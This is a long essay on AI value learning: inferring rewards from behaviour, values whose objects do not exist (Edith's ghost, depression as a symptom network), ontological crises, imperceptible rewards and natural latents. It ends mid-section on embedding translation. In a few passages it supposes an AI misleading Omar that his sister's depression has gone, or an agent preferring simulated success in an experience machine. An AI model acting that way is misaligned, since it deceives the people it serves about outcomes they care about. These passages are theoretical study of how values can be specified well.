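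Yet people often agree about what someone wants and where that person is going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from observation, and that an AI needs such assumptions too. Their theorem concerns only behaviour, so knowledge of how Ruth's brain makes decisions might rule out some of the accounts. But someone would still have to decide which part of the mechanism counts as her values, and Byrnes and Wentworth disagree about that.

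### How accurate must the model of the person be?

Designers have to assume some model of how people choose, and the model will be partly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much harm a small error can do. They first showed that, in any task with continuous actions and for any set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have a very different reward function from the one the AI infers. The squared error can be more than half the largest possible. But this person would have to depart from the model on precisely the actions the AI happened to see, which is unlikely in practice.

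Their second result is more encouraging. Under a smoothness condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between real and predicted behaviour

The divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward function from another. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. The condition roughly requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. The researchers found a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, even though it seems safe to assume.

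They also proved that false beliefs about how the world changes, like Ruth's about the thermostat, cause a divergence at most proportional to the size of the mistake. In a Moon-landing game, they trained a model on how ten people played, often crashing because they misjudged gravity. The AI's estimate of these people's goal improved as its assumptions moved closer to how they really played. However, the goal was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

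This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann. Hong and colleagues assume that, under the correct model of the person, exactly one reward function fits the data best. An AI with roughly the right model of Ruth can expect to do better as the model improves. But the AI can't use the bound to determine whether it started near the right model or near one in which Ruth wants Joan to be unhappy.

### Rewards without reasons

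A different objection is that a reward function is the wrong way to represent a person's values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. An AI using IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. It would then have misunderstood why she got vaccinated, and it couldn't infer that she wants to avoid flu. Similarly, a utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it can't represent that Miriam wants one thing for the sake of another.

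De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating an outcome's value to a person as its value for its own sake plus the difference the person expects it to make to other things they value. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and she thinks getting vaccinated will cut her risk from 15% to 5%. If she doesn't value getting vaccinated for its own sake, it is worth −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1 to her. If she learned she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her.

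Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can partly account for people valuing an action for its effects, since it already distinguishes the reward of a state from its long-run value. If someone gets a flu vaccine, an algorithm that knew what vaccines do could attach the reward to being free of flu. But a reward for vaccination itself would explain the same trip to the clinic, so the AI might still infer the wrong reward. The mistake would matter if flu died out, because the AI could keep booking the person's vaccinations.

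Knowing people's reasons also helps an AI predict values they have never shown. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and safety. This kind of prediction works less well for Ruth's concern for strangers, because if she cares about them for their own sake, that concern doesn't follow from her other values.

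The calculation also has to use the person's own world model, because Miriam values vaccination for the difference she expects it to make. Her expectations could be wrong. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they believe it has almost no effect on their health, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

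## What happens to a value whose object does not exist?

People can value things that don't exist, which is different from being wrong about a real thing, as when someone smokes believing it is harmless. For example, Edith believes that her grandmother's ghost lives in the family farmhouse, and she wants the ghost to be content. When she hears knocking in the walls, she concludes that the ghost is upset.

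An AI that planned with Edith's world model would burn incense to please the ghost, which wouldn't stop the knocking. An AI with a better model would attribute the knocking to the pipes and call a plumber. But the better model has no variable for the ghost's contentment, so it lacks one of the inputs to Edith's utility function. Wentworth describes this dilemma in *The Pointers Problem*. Building a smarter AI doesn't help, because the designers can choose the AI's world model but not Edith's.

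### Three versions of the ghost example

Some readers couldn't see why Wentworth's example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts was a problem. Demski (2021) worked through three versions of it in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*.

In the simplest version, Edith wants the ghost to be content if there is one. If there isn't, nothing violates her wish, and she could keep it even after she stopped believing in ghosts. Suppose her utility function gives 10 points if the ghost is content, 0 if it is upset and 5 if it doesn't exist. In a world without ghosts, every plan gets the same 5 points. These cancel when the AI compares plans, as the terms for strangers did when Ruth decided whether to write to Joan, so the AI can call the plumber and skip the incense.

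An AI should still be careful about the incense. Edith may say she burns it for the ghost, but perhaps she also likes the smell, or her neighbours expect it of her. If the AI threw the incense away because there is no ghost, it might take away something else she values.

Demski then supposes that ghosts are central to a person's morality. The person and nearly everyone they know try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and they explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. Even this is manageable if the person's beliefs and preferences already cover the possibility that ghosts aren't real. The AI can then maximize

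E[u(X) | do(a), no ghosts]

with the person's own conditional beliefs. Suppose telling the truth is worth 8 points to Edith if there is a ghost and 6 if there isn't. The AI should use the 6. It may have trouble finding this number, since Edith has always acted as if there were a ghost, but the number exists.

In Demski's last version, it doesn't. The person wouldn't know what to do with themselves if they found out that ghosts weren't real, and wouldn't trust their own first reaction. Demski lists three things they might do:

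- They might drop the explanations and keep the values, so that they still think lying is wrong.
- They might drop every value that they had explained by ghosts. Physical pleasure, beauty and dancing would survive, but truth, family and diligence would lose most of their importance.
- They might try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted, and keep only the former.

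Perhaps an AI could predict which of these Edith would do. But her reaction might depend on who told her the news and how she was feeling that day, and she doesn't want the AI to treat that reaction as revealing her true values. Demski thinks people in this position need philosophical help, and that this is the main difficulty.

### How much depends on one variable?

Turner replied that this shouldn't worry us much, because only a few of the shards that make up a person's values take the ghost variable as an input. When Edith learns that there is no ghost, those few stop activating and the rest are unaffected, so she still protects her children. Turner accepted that someone could invent a mind in which most values depended on one variable that referred to nothing real, but didn't find that possibility especially troubling.

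This seems right about much of what people value. People often justify a value with a belief that it doesn't depend on. Parents who explain their love for their children by divine command, for example, rarely stop loving them when they lose their faith. But some choices do depend on the belief. If Edith has refused to sell the farmhouse only because the ghost would be homeless, she now has to reconsider the sale.

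Demski worries that the problem extends beyond ghosts. Few of the things people care about appear in fundamental physics, so an AI could predict the world accurately using concepts very different from people's. Nearly all the inputs to human values might then be missing from the AI's model at once, and it wouldn't help that the values were separate.

People can want more tables without believing that tables are basic constituents of the universe. A model that contained only particles would still imply where the tables were, just as it would imply the temperature of a gas. But nothing in such a model would behave as Edith's ghost is supposed to. So whether a variable is basic matters much less than whether anything behaves as the variable was supposed to. For some variables, it is hard to say whether anything does.

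### Depression without a single cause

Demski's main example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden thing that causes low mood, poor sleep and tiredness. He says many psychologists think it is instead a set of problems that reinforce one another.

It is convenient to assume a single hidden cause even if there isn't one. Linking nine symptoms of depression directly to one another takes 36 connections, while linking each of them to one hidden cause takes nine. Demski suggests that we prefer a model with a latent variable if it fits the data at least as well, takes less space to describe and is quick enough to use. A model can meet these conditions even if its latent variable doesn't stand for anything. Yet someone who adopts the variable because it is useful may come to care about it, and want depression itself to go away.

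The psychologists' view, called the network theory, is that the interactions between symptoms make up the disorder rather than result from it, according to *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*. The usual diagnostic manual requires at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day for the same two weeks to diagnose depression, so two people with the diagnosis can share only one symptom. Symptoms could cluster without a common cause. In an example from *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research*, insomnia may lead to fatigue, which can then make it hard to concentrate.

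In the survey *Mental Health Professionals' Attitudes Towards the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, clinicians largely agreed that a network of symptoms characterizes mental disorders, but had very mixed views on whether it explains where disorders come from. Some complained that the theory ignores an underlying biological cause.

Records of symptoms may not show whether the symptoms share a hidden cause. *Three representations of the Ising model* proves that three explanations of data from a standard model of linked yes-or-no variables are statistically indistinguishable: the symptoms might share a hidden cause, affect one another, or all affect who ends up in the data.

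A small example shows how the first two can coincide. Suppose half of a group has a hidden condition. Insomnia and fatigue each affect 80% of the people with the condition and 20% of the people without it, and within each half the two symptoms are independent. Now suppose instead that there is no hidden condition, that half the group has insomnia, and that fatigue affects 68% of those with insomnia and 32% of those without it.

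| | Hidden condition | Insomnia causes fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 34% | 34% |
| Insomnia only | 16% | 16% |
| Fatigue only | 16% | 16% |
| Neither | 34% | 34% |
| Fatigue after a pill ends everyone's insomnia | 50% | 32% |

A trial of the pill could distinguish the two, but a survey of this group could not, however large. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* proposes using such interventions to choose between latent variable models.

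Suppose Omar wants his sister's depression to end, and thinks of it as a single hidden condition. If the network theory is true, the variable in his model refers to nothing. It would be absurd for an AI to tell him that nothing can therefore be done. Demski names two other mistakes. The AI could try to convince Omar that the depression has gone, or it could adopt his model and plan badly. In the example, an AI with Omar's model wouldn't expect sleeping pills to relieve anyone's fatigue, although they would cut fatigue from 50% to 32%.

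So Omar's value survives the loss of its object more easily than Edith's does, because his sister is still miserable, but it becomes less definite. Omar used to think that removing the hidden condition would both relieve her symptoms and stop them from returning. In a network, one can happen without the other. His sister might have no symptoms this month, but the links between them might be so strong that one week of bad sleep would bring them all back. Omar now has to decide how much he cares about relieving her symptoms and how much he cares about preventing their return. He may also be wrong about the links, since *Adaptive and maladaptive emotions in patients with cancer* notes that researchers still need to test the network theory's assumption that symptoms are more strongly connected in patients than in other people.

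### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent can also face this problem alone, if it replaces its world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers an AI whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer mean anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent could avoid it by caring only about its own sensor readings, which are the same under any theory. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an AI usually want it to change the world rather than its readings.

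He suggests a way to translate the goal. Each of his models has a finite number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. It then produces a sensor reading with a probability that depends on the new state.

The translation is a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state, and the new utility is an average of the old ones:

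U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) U_old(s), summed over all old states s

A second map, written φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones. De Blanc wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. If the agent takes a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. With T for the table of transition probabilities under an action and A for the table of sensor probabilities, this means that

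T_new ≈ φ⁻¹ T_old φ  and  A_new ≈ A_old φ

and the same should hold in reverse. A computer searches for the pair of maps that makes the total mismatch as small as possible, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best result from ten searches, the two leftmost new squares matched the first two old squares, and the two rightmost matched the last two. The middle square matched the second and third old squares with a probability of about a half each. The goal became standing at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

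The right end is an easy target because the agent can see when it gets there. If the goal had been to stand on the third square of four, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth square of five and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is a reasonable guess, but not obviously what the goal meant.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models of this kind, not for continuous models or models whose time steps have different lengths, and it would take too much computation for large models. The old and new models must also have the same sensors and possible actions. That may be acceptable when an agent revises its own model, but a person and an AI have different senses and can do different things.

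Edith's ghost illustrates another weakness in de Blanc's method. Suppose she thinks the ghost is content whenever she has burned incense and upset otherwise, and she can see only whether there is ash in the burner. Her old model has two states, one with a contented ghost and ash, and the other with an upset ghost and a clean burner. Her new model also has two states, ash and no ash, which depend on her actions in exactly the same way. De Blanc requires the map between models to depend only on their structure, not on the names of their states. The map therefore matches the contented ghost to the ash, and Edith's new goal is to have ash in the burner.

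If the incense left no ash, the new model would need only one state. Under the best map, the ghost would then be half content and half upset whatever Edith did, so she would have no reason to burn incense. It is hard to see why the ash should make this difference. Demski would prefer a method that fails gracefully when no good translation exists, but a measure of mismatch can't detect the problem here, because the translation into ash has no mismatch.

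The method looks better for depression. The symptoms in the new model behave much as Omar expected, so someone with every symptom would probably correspond to "depressed", and someone with a few partly to "depressed" and partly to "well". Omar's utility would then rise as the symptoms went away. But the map would also determine how much he cares about symptoms compared with the risk of a relapse, by fitting predictions and without reference to anything he wants.

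### Rewards that no experiment could reveal

A different approach is to restrict which goals an agent can have, so that a change of model can't make them meaningless. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa. If the money saves a life, she will probably never see it. An agent like Alice gets rewards that depend on hidden states instead of on what it perceives.

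Kosoy gives a short proof that some goals of this kind are impossible to learn to achieve, and it fits Edith's case well. Suppose she doesn't know whether the ghost likes or hates incense, and each day she either burns some or doesn't. The reward is 1 if the ghost is content and 0 if it is upset, except on the first day, before she has done anything, when it is ½. Edith knows these rules, but the house looks and sounds the same to her whatever the ghost feels.

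Say Edith burns incense on a given day with probability p. She sees the same things whether the ghost likes incense or hates it, so p must be the same in both cases. Her expected reward that day is p if the ghost likes incense and 1 − p if it hates it, which averages ½ for any p. With later rewards discounted by 10% a day, someone who knew the ghost's taste would get 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 in total, while Edith's average over the two cases is 5 whatever she does. Living longer or thinking harder won't reduce the gap.

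Edith could instead count her own estimate as the reward. The reward would then be ½ every day, and she would appear to be doing as well as anyone could. Kosoy points out that this only hides the shortfall, because it compares her with someone who knows how the house works but pretends not to when judging how well things are going.

Kosoy compares such goals to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence would make no difference to the world. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a similar case, calling a problem "hopeless" if any policy might be the best one, as when the agent never observes any rewards. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) suggests planning as if every reward the agent can never observe is as low as possible. For Edith's ghost, this makes all plans equal. It would be a bad rule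 for Alice if she could never check on the people she helped, since she would have to assume that her money did no good.

### Instrumental rewards

Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state is a full list of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe from now on, for every way it might act. Ordinary states are labels inside a model, and any two labels that lead to the same list are the same instrumental state and must get the same reward. Every world model implies such a list for each of its states, so a reward defined on the lists applies to any model the agent might adopt.

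The reward must meet two conditions. It must be continuous, which roughly means that tiny differences in the probabilities can't cause large jumps in reward. It must also respect mixtures. If a state is equivalent to a 30% chance of one state and a 70% chance of another, its reward must be 0.3 times the first state's reward plus 0.7 times the second's. Otherwise the reward would again depend on something no observation could reveal.

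Kosoy proved that every reward of this kind can be estimated without bias by an experiment, which consists of a way of acting that is certain to stop eventually and a rule that scores whatever the agent saw. The average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began, though a single score may be far off. For example, if a closed box has a 30% chance of holding a paperclip, and a paperclip is worth 1, the true reward is 0.3, but an agent that opens the box scores either 1 or 0. Kosoy also proved the converse, that every such experiment defines a reward that meets the conditions.

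The agent doesn't need to see its reward while it earns it. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants paperclips and has a sealed box. Levers on the outside control tools inside that can bend scrap metal into paperclips. A shutter lets the machine look in, but opening it makes the tools thrash and ruin the work. The machine should open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, and otherwise leave it closed. Kosoy also proved that, under some conditions, an agent can mix experiments with ordinary work so that its average shortfall approaches zero as it gives more weight to the future. One condition is that the agent can't make irreversible mistakes.

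Depression passes Kosoy's test because the two explanations of insomnia and fatigue predict the same result for every survey but different effects of the pill. They are therefore different instrumental states, and Omar can prefer one to the other. If two theories predicted the same result for every possible treatment and brain scan, he couldn't prefer one to the other, though he probably wouldn't mind.

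A ghost that actually knocked on walls would pass too. Edith's reward would then depend on patterns of knocking and how they responded to incense, and it would still be defined if the plumber stopped the noise. But whoever specified the reward would have had to assign a number to the house without a ghost. This is Demski's second version, in which Edith already knows what she would want. Kosoy's definition requires a reward for every possible world, so it doesn't help someone who doesn't know what they would want if there were no ghost.

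### What the restriction leaves out

Kosoy's rule excludes many things people care about, most clearly what happens after their own death. If an agent's observations stop when it dies, all futures after its death look alike to it and get the same reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a robot bodyguard that could save its client only by blocking bullets with its body. The robot should care whether the client survives, but an instrumental reward can't give it that preference. Such a reward also can't capture why a parent buys life insurance.

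Kosoy considers several repairs. One is to suppose that the dead agent can still observe the world but not affect it, which she thinks is too fragile to rely on. Another is to let the agent learn from an adviser which outcomes after its death are good. She speculates that people who sacrifice themselves may have learned what to value from the society around them.

Values about the past are also a problem. Suppose Edith wants her grandmother to have died without pain, and no surviving evidence could show whether she did. A painless death and a painful one lead to the same future observations, so they are one instrumental state. Kosoy also defines a broader class of rewards that can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, but that would help only if Edith had been at the bedside.

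Nozick's experience machine is an even harder case. Someone inside a perfect machine would observe exactly what they would observe if their success were real, so the two lives are the same instrumental state. An agent with purely instrumental rewards would have no objection to the machine, and would plug in if simulated success were easier to arrange than real success. Under the broader definition, the agent could value life in the machine less because it remembers plugging in. But this wouldn't help in the case of the deceived businessman, who had no such memory.

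Wentworth gives a more ordinary case, in which people pay to have their names engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removed the plaque just before launch, the customers might never find out, but they would not have got what they paid for.

These cases suggest that the restriction is too strong as an account of what people value. Kosoy's proof shows that nobody can learn to serve certain values better, but that doesn't make those values empty. Suppose Edith is 80% sure that the ghost likes incense, because her grandmother was. She will never be surer, but burning it has an expected reward of 0.8 a day and not burning it has 0.2, so she has a clear reason to burn it. Kosoy allows that an agent could act on its beliefs in this way if we stopped requiring it to learn, though its choices would then always depend on its starting beliefs. That may seem an unreasonable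 way to live when the value concerns a ghost, but it seems better than indifference when the value concerns a client's survival or a grandmother's pain.

### A fixed outline with changing details

Kosoy later suggested another answer in a review of Wentworth's post. She pointed out that a person is always learning, so it is misleading to treat their present world model as fixed. She proposed that a loose outline of the world stays fixed instead. The outline has its own states, and the person's rewards attach to these. It gives a range of permitted probabilities for how one state leads to another, rather than exact ones.

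Every hypothesis the person can consider refines this outline. It can have any number of extra states, but it must map each of them to a state in the outline, and its probabilities must stay within the permitted range. A detailed state has the same reward as the outline state it maps to. As in de Blanc's method, the map runs from the new model to the old one, but here each hypothesis includes the map from the start, so nobody has to search for it after a crisis.

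Suppose Omar's outline has two states, "well" and "depressed", and allows a treated patient a 10% to 50% chance of recovering in a month. A network hypothesis might describe patients by their number of symptoms, with five or more mapping to "depressed". If patients with nine symptoms have a 12% chance of dropping below five in a month, and patients with five symptoms have a 45% chance, both are within Omar's range, so the hypothesis is a permitted refinement. Omar can come to believe it and will still want his sister to be well, though his old variable now covers several conditions he had never distinguished.

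The width of the range matters. If patients with five symptoms really recovered 70% of the time, the correct hypothesis would fall outside the range, and Omar could never adopt it, however strong the evidence. But if the outline permitted anything from 0% to 100% and placed no other limits on what "depressed" could mean, it would also permit a hypothesis in which "depressed" meant "owns a blue hat". The outline has to be loose enough to allow for surprises but tight enough that "depressed" still refers to what Omar cares about, and Kosoy's sketch doesn't include a way to find that balance.

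The outcome for Edith depends on which states her outline contains. If the only ones are "the ghost is content" and "the ghost is upset", every hypothesis must assign the house to one or the other. She could accept the plumber's explanation of the knocking, but her model would still include a ghost that never did anything, and again no experience could guide her. Kosoy left open what an agent can be sure of learning when several of its hypotheses predict the same observations. If Edith's outline also has a state for "there is no ghost", with its own reward, she can stop believing in the ghost and carry on. But someone who doesn't know what she would value without the ghost can't specify that reward.

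It is also uncertain whether people have a fixed outline. Spelke's inborn systems might be part of one, but they include nothing like depression. In an earlier exchange with Kosoy, Demski suggested that people might value beautiful things that nobody ever sees, and that it isn't clear what objects such a value is about. Kosoy found this too vague to make sense of, though she could imagine someone valuing wild nature if it were part of their innate picture of the world. In her view, people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and an AI would have to learn how they change by studying people, because principles of rationality don't determine how they change.

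## When can one mind's hidden variable be expressed in another's?

Omar's concern about depression can survive a change of world model only if something in the new model determines whether his sister counts as depressed. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still be very different inside. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this point and ask when one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another agent's, whatever the other agent's model looks like.

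### Two models of the same telephone calls

Suppose Joan rings Ruth twice in one week, and her mood doesn't change between the calls. As before, Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that Joan is happy, and she expects Joan to sound cheerful in 90% of calls if she is happy and 50% if she isn't. An AI explains the calls using a different hidden variable with two equally likely values. The AI expects Joan to sound cheerful in 96.3% of calls for one value and 59.7% for the other.

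| | Ruth's model | The AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Both calls cheerful | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Only the first cheerful | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Only the second cheerful | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Neither cheerful | 8.2% | 8.2% |

The two models give the same probabilities for every pair of calls, but no rule can turn the AI's variable into Ruth's. A rule whose input is a fifty-fifty variable can output "happy" 0%, 50% or 100% of the time, but never 70%. With a third call, the models' predictions differ slightly. The probability that all three calls are cheerful is 54.8% in Ruth's model and 55.3% in the AI's.

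More data doesn't always help identify a hidden variable. Psychologists often explain people's scores on several tests by a hidden factor, such as verbal ability. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats this kind of model as a minimal version of the AI systems that learn hidden variables. The factors remain partly indeterminate even when we know how many there are and have settled how to rotate them.

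The more closely the observations determine a hidden variable, the less that variable can differ between two models that fit equally well. Suppose the test scores account for 70% of the variance in verbal ability. We can make a rival factor by keeping the part that the scores predict and reversing the sign of the rest. The rival is related to every test in exactly the same way, so it fits equally well, but its correlation with the original is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Testing more people wouldn't change this, but adding more tests would raise the correlation, to 0.9 if the scores then accounted for 95% of the variance.

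### The theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes this idea precise. Suppose a rail strike closes the stations at York and Hull on 20% of days. On other days, York's trains leave from platform 1 or 2 and Hull's from platform A or B, with each station's platform chosen by a separate coin toss. Let X₁ be what a camera at York shows and X₂ what a camera at Hull shows.

| | Hull closed | Hull platform A | Hull platform B |
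|---|---|---|---|
| York closed | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| York platform 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| York platform 2 | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Ruth explains these pictures with a hidden variable Λ, which is whether there is a strike. An AI explains them with some other variable. The theorem involves three conditions:

- *Agreement on observables.* Ruth and the AI give the same probability to every pair of pictures.
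- *Mediation.* Once we know the hidden variable, neither picture tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). If Ruth knows there is no strike, York's platform gives her no clue to Hull's.
- *Redundancy.* Each picture is enough to work out the hidden variable, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either camera shows whether there is a strike.

A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Suppose Ruth and the AI agree on the observables, and each of their hidden variables mediates between the pictures. Ruth's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the AI's, whichever mediating variable the AI uses, if and only if Ruth's variable is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of the AI's variable could then work out the value of Ruth's.

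To see why naturalness is enough, suppose the AI's variable had a value that left the chance of a strike at 50%. Given that value, York would have a 50% chance of being closed, and Hull a 50% chance of being open. The AI's variable makes the two pictures independent, so York would be closed and Hull open 25% of the time, which never happens. The same contradiction arises for any chance of a strike strictly between 0% and 100%, so every value of the AI's variable must determine whether there is a strike. It may also determine other things, such as York's platform. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point in terms of information: the AI's variable must contain any information that both pictures contain, including whether there is a strike.

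In the other direction, Ruth wants a guarantee that holds for every AI that meets the conditions. One such AI could use York's picture as its hidden variable. This satisfies mediation because once York's picture is known, Hull's gives no further information about it. Ruth's variable must therefore be a function of York's picture. Another AI could use Hull's picture, so Ruth's variable must be a function of that as well. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition. Ruth's variable must also mediate, because otherwise she could get the guarantee with a useless variable, such as one that always equals 1.

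It follows that if Ruth and the AI both have natural latents for the same two observables, each variable determines the other. They can differ only in how they label the values.

### Gases and coins

Exact natural latents are rare outside invented examples, but Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version of their result that tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer in any small region gives nearly the same reading, so each region nearly determines the temperature. The molecules move chaotically, so once we know the temperature, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting a distant one. Another mind may model the gas very differently, but if it predicts both regions as well as we do and has variables that explain the link between them, those variables must nearly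 determine the temperature.

For the coin example, Wentworth and Lorell measured the error in bits of entropy, a unit of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a certain result has none. Carol's coin is equally likely to have any bias from always tails to always heads. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly, because the tosses are independent once we know it. The majority result of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority.

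After seeing only the second batch, Carol has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about who won the first. Nearly all of it comes from coins that are almost fair. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits. The general theorem limits the uncertainty about one variable given the other to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the coin's bias determines the winner to within about 0.12 bits. Counting each batch's error separately halves this limit, because Carol can read the first batch's winner from that batch without error.

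The result can also help researchers interpret neural networks. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives an example in which one agent explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while another uses a large neural network that nobody understands. If researchers find a pattern of activity in the network that mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, they know that it approximately encodes the die's bias.

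### What the theorem requires

The tolerance for error doesn't extend to the first condition, which requires Ruth and the AI to agree exactly about the two observables. Even small disagreements can sometimes break the result. An advanced AI will predict many things better than people do, so the condition will often fail. But it applies only to those two observables, so Ruth and an AI could share a variable for rail strikes while disagreeing completely about the stock market.

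The two minds also have to divide the data in the same way, and the division can determine whether a variable is natural. One roll of a die reveals very little about its bias, whereas 500 rolls reveal a lot. So the bias is close to natural between two batches of 500 rolls, but not between two single rolls.

For many sets of data, no natural latent exists. An exact one exists only if some fact can be read off each observable separately and the observables are independent once we know that fact. The table of stations meets both conditions. Joan's two calls don't, because all four combinations of cheerful and gloomy calls can occur, so nothing about the first call is certain to show up in the second. The calls are still correlated, but no explanation of the correlation is guaranteed to translate into another mind's variables. This is why Ruth and the AI could have such different variables for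 the same calls.

Wentworth and Lorell have also studied a weaker kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. It requires only that, after seeing one observable, we learn nothing more about the variable from the other, not that we can tell exactly what the variable is from either one alone. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave the example of a cold room that fogs the mirror and gives someone goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperatures, a person who has seen the foggy mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but still doesn't know exactly what it is. They do know whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror, and this simpler variable is natural in the strict sense.

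Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in real data, so it would be useful to know that a deterministic one always exists nearby. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of this in August 2025. Harwood and Gillen (2026) describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* how they found a fatal flaw after working through the proof for about 20 hours. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew it, and in August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, which he produced with AI models and checked with the proof-checking program Lean.

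The new proof shows that the total error of the best strict latent is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic one. The multiple was originally 1,771, and other people have since reduced it to 96. For a stochastic error of 0.001 bits, this lowers the maximum strict error from nearly 1.8 bits, more than the uncertainty about a coin toss, to about 0.1 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true multiple is about 2. The theorem about translation doesn't depend on this proof, because it uses only the strict version.

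### Variables that observation doesn't settle

A more serious limit for human values is that people care about things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining. Collecting more calls seems to get Ruth round this. Suppose Joan's happiness stays the same for two years, and she rings 26 times a year. In Ruth's crude model, counting a year as happy if at least 19 of its calls were cheerful gives the right answer about 99% of the time. Each year's calls then nearly determine whether Joan is happy, and once we know whether she is, the two years' calls are independent. Joan's happiness is therefore close to a natural latent, so an AI that predicts the calls as Ruth does, and can explain the link between the two years, must have something close to Ruth's variable.

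But the calls show only that Joan is the sort of person who sounds cheerful 90% of the time, which Ruth's crude model equates with being happy. In a more realistic model, the calls depend on Joan's telephone manner, and a few people with a cheerful manner are miserable. Joan's manner is then close to natural, but her happiness is not, because no number of calls would show which people are pretending. An AI with a variable for manner and none for happiness could predict every call as well as Ruth does. Since Ruth's variable isn't natural, the second half of the theorem implies that she can't have the guarantee.

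The theorem measures error by entropy, which is an average, and this makes the problem worse. Suppose one in 150 people with a cheerful manner is miserable. The uncertainty about whether such a person is happy is then about 0.058 bits, the same as Carol's uncertainty about the first batch. A translation that counted everyone with a cheerful manner as happy would be within that error, but it would miss every case in which Ruth's friend needed help.

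Other kinds of evidence can help. Joan might keep a diary and confide in her daughter. If the diary and the daughter would each reveal how she felt, her happiness would be nearly natural between those two observables, and an AI that could predict both would need a variable for it. The hidden genocide in Wentworth's example is similar, since mass graves and missing people would each reveal it to anyone who looked. The theorem helps less with a person who hides her feelings from everyone, or with whether Edith's grandmother died without pain.

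Ruth has no guarantee, but every real AI could still have her variable. The theorem covers every mind that meets its conditions, including the peculiar one whose only explanation of the pictures is York's camera. Real AI systems learn from what people have written and photographed, and many learn in similar ways, so it makes sense to ask how much they have in common in practice.

### What trained models have in common

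Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. This would be impossible unless babies had already narrowed down what the word might mean, perhaps with the help of inborn concepts. AI models might narrow down possible meanings in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable.

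*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided some of the most striking evidence for it. Many language models turn a text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Different models usually give quite different lists to the same text. Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between two models' lists without showing it both models' lists for the same text. The system had to produce lists that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, recover the original list when it translated there and back, and preserve how similar the texts were to one another.

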